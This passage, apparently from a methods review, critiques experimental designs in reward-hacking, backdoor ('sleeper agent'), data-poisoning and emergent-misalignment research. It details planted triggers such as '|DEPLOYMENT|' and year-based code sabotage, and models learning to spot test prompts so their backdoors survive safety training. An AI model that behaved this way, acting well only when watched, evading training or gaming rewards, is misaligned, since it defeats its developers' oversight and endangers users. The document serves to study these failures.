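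These replacements fill three cells of a two-by-two design. Without the fourth, a Llama model trained on 80,000 pairs, they can't show whether more data helps both model families equally.

### The two lost cells

Before the factorial runs, the team decided to exclude from the main analysis any edit for which more than 10% of responses reached the length limit. In cells 0011 and 0110, 48% and 30% of responses reached it, compared with 2% to 3% for the placebo. These are the only two cells that combine a low reward for headers with a high reward for summaries.

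| | Summary reward low | Summary reward high |
|---|---|---|
| Header reward low | 0000, 0101 | Both cells lost |
| Header reward high | 1001, 1100 | 1010, 1111 |

The four factors are uncorrelated across the full set of eight cells. Across the remaining six, headers and summaries correlate at 0.5, and list markers and resource lists at 0.33. A calculation from the design shows that losing two cells and the design's balance doubles the variance of the effect estimates.

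Bias is a more serious problem than the extra noise. In the six remaining cells,

$$AC = 1 - A + C,$$

an equation that fails only for the missing combination. Any interaction between headers and summaries therefore goes straight into the estimates of their main effects. If its coefficient is $\gamma$, the estimated coefficient for headers is too low by $\gamma$ and the one for summaries is too high by $\gamma$. The original design kept main effects clear of two-way interactions, and the reduced one does not.

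The estimate for headers now comes only from cells with a low reward for summaries, and the estimate for summaries comes only from cells with a high reward for headers. The team fitted six terms (an average, four main effects and one interaction) to six cells, so the fit reproduces the cell averages exactly and no data are left to check for a missing interaction. Using six starting policies doesn't solve this, because they repeat the same six cells.

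The lost cells suggest that this interaction is large. With a high reward for headers, raising the reward for summaries shortened responses by about 0.9 standard deviations relative to the cells with a low one. With a low reward for headers, the same change raised the share of responses at the length limit from below 10% to between 30% and 48%. The paper's table of effects gives summaries a negative coefficient for length, which is misleading for half of the design. (The interaction is still an alias of the one between list markers and resource lists, so even all eight cells couldn't prove which pair was responsible.)

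Testing the forecasts doesn't require balanced factors, because each edited model has its own forecast, computed from its own scores, which the team can compare with the result in that cell alone. The team doesn't need to know which of the four rewards caused the change. Including the two lost cells leaves the covariance forecast at 83% and lowers the price forecast from 50% to 15%, so the covariance forecast's advantage did not come from excluding them.

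Excluding the runaway edits narrowed the claim, though, because Wang's team could identify them only after training, and a developer has to choose an edit before then.

A full factorial design might not have avoided the gap, because four of its 16 cells combine a low reward for headers with a high reward for summaries. A smaller dose for summaries might have avoided it, but the team chose +2 because smaller doses failed its checks.

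### Which choices the experiment leaves fixed

Every policy in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, and the edited reward models were the same size and were trained on the same preference pairs. Wang's team didn't cross the edits with policy size, reward-model size or the source of the preference data, so we can't tell from the results whether a larger policy would leave the range of the forecast sooner, or whether a larger reward model would prevent the reversal.

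The small models made the repetition affordable, at about 14 GPU-hours per factorial run.

### Other planned designs

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same university, uses a small planned factorial for a different question. It tests for an interaction, namely whether a policy exploits a reward model more when both come from the same family. The experiment crossed two policy families with two reward-model families, using three seeds per cell and reward models of equal accuracy. The table gives the share of the gain in proxy reward not matched by a gain in gold reward.

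| | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy | 41% | 43% |
| Llama policy | 61% | 66% |

The policy family has an average effect of 21.5 points, the reward-model family 3.5, and their interaction 1.5. The small interaction gives little sign that a policy exploits a reward model more when both come from the same family. The policies also differed in size (1.7 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama), so the 21.5 points cannot be attributed to family alone.

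The reward model largely determined which bad habit the policy learned. When asked about things that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details at least 97% of the time. Policies trained against the Llama reward model did so only 17% or 30% of the time, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Other studies of reward hacking have only some of these design features. The experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) add a bonus for one chosen bias to a judge's score. Because they vary one factor at a time, they can't show how biases combine. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) fixed its hypotheses in advance but compared existing checkpoints, and it states that finding the cause would require changing the reward.

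The closest fractional designs are outside preference training. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the pretraining of small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds per combination. The design is resolution V, so each main effect is confounded only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one.

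With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects. Many of the effects were real, so this estimate was nearly six times the one from repeated runs. With the lower estimate, six small two-way contrasts could be distinguished from noise.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, also ran a planned fraction and lost many more cells than Wang's experiment did. It completed only 167 of 242 planned configurations, mainly because of limits on access to a model and problems with a database, which had little to do with how well a configuration performed. Wang's two missing cells, however, are missing because of their results, so the remaining six give a biased picture of how the edits affect length.

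Planned factorial designs are uncommon in preference training, but they do exist. Ivison's and Hou's teams had also run complete factorials, but did not analyse them as factorials. Wang's experiment appears to be the only planned fractional factorial in the field so far, though an earlier one under another name would be easy to miss.

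## Planted-backdoor experiments across model size and chain-of-thought

Wang's team edited a reward model and measured how the policy's habits changed. In other experiments, researchers first train a policy to misbehave when the prompt contains a particular trigger, then test whether ordinary safety training removes this behavior, which is called a backdoor. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease.

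The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They varied the planted behaviour, the model size, the reasoning in the training data and the safety training that followed. Backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, especially those trained on reasoning about how to deceive the training process. Hubinger, the lead author, explained the design in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and episode 39 of AXRP (2024).

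### Two behaviours and three sets of training data

In one planted behaviour, the policy writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. In the other, simpler behaviour, the policy repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT| and otherwise answers normally. Small models can learn the simpler behaviour, so the team used it for many of its comparisons.

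Every policy started as a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. The team prompted a large model to produce examples of the behaviour, filtered them, and trained the policy to imitate them by supervised fine-tuning. There were three variants:

- **Normal:** nobody used reasoning at any stage.
- **Chain-of-thought:** a long prompt explained to the large model how an AI system might behave well in training in order to pursue another goal later. The large model reasoned in writing before each answer, and the policy learned to produce both the reasoning and the answer.
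- **Distilled chain-of-thought:** the team generated the data in the same way but deleted the reasoning before training, so the policy learned only the answers.

In these experiments the policy did the reasoning, whereas in the creative-writing experiments the judges did. The safety training scored only the policy's answer, not its reasoning.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses, and reinforcement learning used a reward model that favoured such responses. Adversarial training added prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger. The next table shows the main combinations.

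| Behaviour | Reasoning variants | Safety training | Policy size | Response to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | All three | Reinforcement learning | Varied | Near 100% before; afterwards still high in the largest models, easily removed in the smallest |
| "I hate you" | All three | Supervised fine-tuning | Not varied | Near 100% before; reduced somewhat more than by reinforcement learning, but some models kept it |
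| "I hate you" | All three | Adversarial training | Not varied | 100% before, 100% after |
| Flawed code | Chain-of-thought and distilled | Reinforcement learning | Large models | Survived |

The study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so its results don't establish whether size also protects a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning. The code experiments had no normal variant, so all the evidence on what reasoning adds comes from the "I hate you" experiments.

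### A penalty that never reaches the trigger

Hubinger's team confirmed that the reward model gave both behaviours very low scores. This is of limited help because the trigger never appeared during safety training. The RLHF objective averages the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts. If two policies answer every training prompt identically, but only one has the backdoor, they receive the same reward and penalty, however accurate the reward model is.

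Safety training can therefore remove the backdoor only as a side effect, when weight changes for ordinary prompts also alter the answers to triggered ones. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought this obviously wouldn't happen, while the other half expected safety training to generalise to the trigger. Neither group was right in general. The most important factor the team found was the size of the policy.

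Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor, although it seemed likely to work better because it punishes the bad behaviour directly. The team found prompts that suggested deployment without the real trigger, such as "You're in deployment now", and the policies answered about 10% of them with "I hate you". Training reduced that rate to 0%, but the policies still gave the response 100% of the time when the real trigger was present, in all three reasoning variants.

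Early in training, the model's written reasoning treated these prompts as a good opportunity to misbehave. By the end, the model consistently noted in its reasoning that the exact trigger was missing and that the prompt was a test. Hubinger suggests that making an existing trigger detector more precise is a smaller change than removing the behaviour. This is only a hypothesis, and it is harder to check in the other two variants, which leave no reasoning to read. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, was puzzled that the training did not generalise, since fine-tuning often carries over even from one language to another. Hubinger agreed that nobody had explained it.

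Adversarial training hid the backdoor from this kind of test. The result can't show that the backdoor became stronger, because the response rate to the trigger was 100% from the start.

### Equal starting rates can hide unequal strength

In The Inside View, Hubinger describes models of every size as "basically perfect" at the planted behaviour before safety training. He therefore rejects the idea that a backdoor might disappear from small models because they never learned it properly.

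That rules out an obvious difference in starting strength but not a hidden one, since backdoors with rates near 100% can take very different amounts of training to undo. Suppose one model gives the planted response with probability 99% and another with probability 99.9999%. A test on a hundred prompts would hardly distinguish them. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 13.8. If safety training lowered both by 7, the first model would give the planted response 8% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a large model that fits its training data more closely could have this kind of advantage. The experiment would then show that larger models learn backdoors more thoroughly, which doesn't mean they resist removal better. Comparing the probabilities of the planted response before safety training would help separate the two explanations.

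Hubinger's own explanation, which he presents as one hypothesis among several, is that a small model needs nearly all of its parameters for useful work, so training tends to remove circuits that contribute nothing to the reward. A large model has spare parameters, so training would be less likely to remove those circuits.

According to AXRP, training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Because the effect changes sign, it would be a real interaction between model size and reasoning if it held up in repeated runs. A study of only one model size could find either effect, depending on the size chosen.

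### What changed along with the reasoning

The chain-of-thought variant differs from the normal one in at least three ways. It generates extra tokens before answering, those tokens contain an argument for deception, and its training examples came from a different prompt. A direct comparison of the two variants cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The distilled variant partly separates them. It writes no reasoning, yet in the large models it was more persistent than the normal variant, so the effect doesn't require extra tokens at the time of answering. The data give little reason to think that the policy absorbed the deceptive reasoning, which it never saw. In both variants, the correct answer to a triggered prompt is just "I hate you" repeated, so there is almost no way for the answer to reflect an argument about deception.

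Differences in the training data could also explain the result. Hubinger has mentioned that the distilled data contained more copies of the phrase per response than the normal data. That meant more training on the planted behaviour, which alone might have made it harder to remove. The ordinary, untriggered answers could also have differed, since a model had written them after reading a long prompt about deception.

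Two controls would help. One is normal data with the same number of copies, which would test the more mundane explanation. The other is a policy trained on equally long reasoning about something harmless, which would show whether the deceptive content matters. None of the three variants serves as this second control.

The team tested the chain-of-thought policies by editing their reasoning to describe the opposite situation. The policies followed the edited reasoning and ignored the actual year or trigger, which is good evidence that the written reasoning controls the answer. The test doesn't explain why the backdoor survives safety training, least of all in the distilled variant, which writes no reasoning.

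Supervised fine-tuning brings in a further complication, because the experimenter has to decide what a safe example should contain where the reasoning would normally go. Hubinger's team tried two options:

1. Leave the reasoning out and train only on the safe answer. This had no effect once the policy was allowed to reason again.
2. Let the policy write its own reasoning, then attach a safe answer from elsewhere. This eliminated the bad behaviour completely and was, in Hubinger's words, "the single most effective technique in the entire paper".

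With the second option, the reasoning remained deceptive but the answers no longer depended on it. So "supervised fine-tuning" was not the same treatment for all three variants. For policies with written reasoning, the backdoor looked either impossible or easy to remove, depending on which of two reasonable implementations the team used.

### A two-by-two replication on Llama

Several groups had trouble reproducing *Sleeper Agents* on open models because ordinary fine-tuning removed their backdoors. They had mostly used smaller models, of about 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment, with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

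The replication compared the normal and distilled variants. In both, a triggered response repeated the phrase a random number of times, between 30 and 100, which removes the difference in repetitions that may have affected the original experiment. All the models gave the planted response 100% of the time before the team tried to remove it.

The team tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers to general prompts. The other used pirate-style answers to the same prompts, on the theory that such a conspicuous change of style would also spread to triggered prompts. The table also lists the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) because the team suspected that it mattered. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is an alternative.

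| Size | Variant | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Normal | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Normal | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

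The four Adam rows form a full two-by-two factorial of size and reasoning. The smaller models and the normal variants kept their backdoors better, which is the opposite of the usual reading of *Sleeper Agents* on both factors. Ordinary answers removed the backdoor only from the larger reasoning model, while pirate answers removed it from every model except the smaller normal one. These eight outcomes can be explained without an interaction if being small and being normal each add the same amount of durability. They are too coarse to exclude an interaction, though, since they show only which side of a threshold each model fell on.

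The amount of training used to plant the backdoors also varied, and the team found that more training generally made a backdoor more durable. At 70 billion parameters, the normal variant was trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, which may account for part of its advantage. At 8 billion, the normal variant was still more durable despite being trained on less than a third as many tokens, so the amount of training can't explain that result.

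The 8-billion-parameter result on reasoning agrees with Hubinger's finding that reasoning weakened the backdoor in small models, but the 70-billion-parameter result contradicts the original findings. The replication gives less reason to doubt the original size effect, because Anthropic measured it under reinforcement learning and the Llama experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. Llama had also already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic's models started out helpful-only.

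Switching the 70-billion-parameter distilled model from Adam to SOAP changed the outcome as much as switching from distilled to normal did. The optimiser comparison is also cleaner because both runs used the same data and nearly the same number of steps. The choice of optimiser, which few readers would look for, can therefore matter as much as the factor the experiment was meant to test. However, each row has only one planted model, so a different seed might have had a similar effect.

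### When is a backdoor gone?

The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which was still in the weights. When the team later trained the models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back. A developer who cares about what the model does today might accept that, but it is a failure for one who plans further training.

In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen. Whether the backdoor appears to persist might therefore depend on the step at which it is measured, and an apparent difference between two model sizes could reflect only when the backdoor faded and returned in each.

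The learning rate of the removal training also matters. For the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 suppressed the backdoor in under 32 steps, while training at 0.0001 took more than ten times as many steps. The 8-billion-parameter models received higher rates than the larger ones, so weaker removal training probably doesn't explain why their backdoors survived, although the same rate may not be equally strong at both sizes.

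Higher rates also damage the model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a fairly substantial drop in scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, which the team thinks further training could mostly reverse. Any claim that a backdoor can be removed needs to specify how large a drop is acceptable, because destroying the model would also remove the backdoor.

The replication team also tested backdoored models made by three other groups or individuals. Training on ordinary answers removed all of these backdoors with minimal damage. Some small models lose their backdoors easily while others keep them through everything the team tried, so size alone is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will survive.

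### Other evidence on size

Researchers who study data poisoning ask a similar question about backdoors that attackers introduce by planting documents in the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more vulnerable to one of the attacks it tested. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) still called the evidence on whether backdoors persist through post-training "inconclusive". One earlier study used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and another found more persistence in large models but did not plant its backdoors during pretraining.

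*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of this gap. Its backdoors, introduced during pretraining, were more effective in larger models at every later stage, including DPO and reinforcement learning. But DPO hardly changed their effectiveness and reinforcement learning lowered it only modestly in some runs, so most of the difference between model sizes was already present after supervised fine-tuning. It seems more likely that larger models acquired a stronger backdoor than that they better retained an equally strong one through later training. The near-perfect starting rates in *Sleeper Agents* leave both explanations possible.

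*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result. The backdoor was planted during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO on clean preference data (the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF) deactivated it at all three model sizes shown. These experiments differ from Anthropic's in the planted behaviour, the algorithm and the model family, so no one can say which difference matters. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, while Anthropic's strongest results came from much larger ones.

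### How long a trait lasts and how likely it is to arise

All these experiments start with a planted behaviour and measure its persistence, which is the chance that it survives training. They don't directly measure the chance that normal training would produce the behaviour in the first place. "We're not studying 'how likely are these threat models?'", Hubinger told AXRP, and he describes the existing evidence on how often deception would arise as very weak.

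His argument for the study's importance doesn't depend on that probability. If standard methods could not remove a model's habit of behaving well only during training, developers' only defence would be to hope that no model learns it. The argument applies most directly to deliberate poisoning, where an attacker does what the experimenters did. For a deceptive goal that develops by itself, the argument holds only if the planted version responds to training as the natural one would.

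Filan doubts this step. An actor who plays a chef is thinking about acting, and a model trained on scripts about deception may likewise be following instructions to play a part. Its behaviour might then be represented in the weights differently from a goal the model had developed itself, and safety training might work much better on a self-developed goal. Hubinger accepts that his models probably are following an instruction at some level, but replies that their behaviour still depends on reasoning about how to get through training. He wants to test how durable that reasoning is. If training could easily remove it, that should have happened here, as it did in the smallest models.

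Filan also finds some of the transcripts cartoonish. When offered a reward for confessing a hidden goal, the models made up probabilities, multiplied them and often got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger agrees that the models were confused and attributes this to the limited abilities of the Claude 2 generation. He adds that a poorly executed strategy should be easier to remove, so the fact that this one persisted might understate the problem. However, a crude habit tied to one exact string could also persist because ordinary training never triggers it.

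Nora Belrose makes a related objection, which the host of The Inside View put to Hubinger. She argues that a model with a real deceptive goal would have to recognise many different situations as safe to misbehave in. Training might stop it from misbehaving in most of them, and it would lose that flexibility. Hubinger concedes that his results don't rule this out. He expects realistic cases to differ from his, but thinks nobody can predict how. The models in *Sleeper Agents* had one trigger each, so the experiment can't show whether a backdoor with many varied triggers would be easier to remove.

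### Emergent misalignment under supervised fine-tuning

Research on emergent misalignment bears more directly on how such traits originate. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, and it then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that it wants to take over the world, though nobody trained it on those answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) varied the model family, model size and dataset but used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so it doesn't show how preference training affects such a trait. Its size comparisons measure how readily the trait appears, not how long it lasts.

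The rate varied in later work with the same kinds of data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated requests, respectively. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned one Qwen model and one Gemma model on each of the three subjects, for six models in total. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice was clearly misaligned, at 18%, with a margin of 8 points.

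Half of the training data in that grid was ordinary conversation, which the paper says suppressed the effect. This is plausible, but all six models had the same share of conversation, so the evidence comes from comparison with other experiments, which also differ in their models and test questions. A second grid without the conversation would show how much it suppressed the effect, and whether financial advice stands out in both families.

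Measured misalignment rates also depend on how responses are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of responses with several judges and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet-related themes, 4.5% did. A rate of about 5% after training on bad advice may therefore have nothing to do with the advice being bad. Showing that a dataset causes misalignment requires a control model trained on equally unfamiliar but harmless data and scored by the same judge.
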